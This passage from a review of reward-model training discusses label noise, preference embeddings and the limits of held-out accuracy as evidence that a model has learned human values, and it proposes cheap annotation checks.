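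Dong and colleagues tested this with simulated preferences and with real data on jokes, sushi and chatbot conversations. As they made the embeddings more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. They conclude that the best level depends on the dataset. But if a more detailed embedding keeps everything in the simpler one, it can't raise the lowest achievable error, because the model could ignore the extra detail. The rise in the total at high levels of detail therefore probably reflects how well the researchers fitted the scores, not an unavoidable effect of the added detail.

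The result is also weak evidence about whether people's values are coherent. A developer could reduce the agreement cost by hiding the differences that people disagree about, but the disagreement would remain. Dong and colleagues measured success by how well the scores fitted the pooled choices, so they did not test whether a better fit serves anyone better.

### Why fitting more labels is not enough

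Horter and colleagues and the response-time analysis both used facts with a right answer that did not depend on the annotators' choices, such as the solution to a puzzle or the angle of a bar. Neither test compared a learned reward with what a particular person valued. The usual test of a reward model is even less independent of human choices, because it measures how well the model predicts choices that developers held out of training.

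Wu showed how little this test can reveal by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the HH-RLHF training data. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller of two reward models stayed above 61% accuracy with 30% of the labels swapped. But the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers fell by half when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

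Randomly swapping preference labels shrinks the gaps between options without reversing their order. If people prefer A 80% of the time and a developer swaps 30% of the labels at random, the labels still favor A 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). With enough labels, symmetric noise therefore does limited damage to a ranking.

Errors concentrated on particular pairs do more damage. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in score, the reward model lost nearly all of its signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. In another test, Wu used reward models trained on swapped labels to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each prompt. With half of the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, although the reward model scored them higher as the number of answers grew. Wu judged the picks with a reward model trained on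 the original labels, so even this test assumed that the original human choices were right.

If annotators make the same mistake in the training data and the held-out data, a reward model that learns the mistake will score better on the held-out data. Suppose most annotators prefer an answer because it sounds confident and overlook an error in it. A reward model that rewards confidence will predict their held-out choices well, while one that penalizes the error will score worse. Held-out accuracy therefore can't show whether a model has learned annotators' values or their shared mistakes, or which defense is right.

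Developers could collect some of the missing evidence cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each annotator 5% to 8% of their items again, with at least 20 others in between. For 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. Repeats can expose random answers but not stable mistakes, so Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest rewording some items without changing their meaning, and interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understood the criteria.
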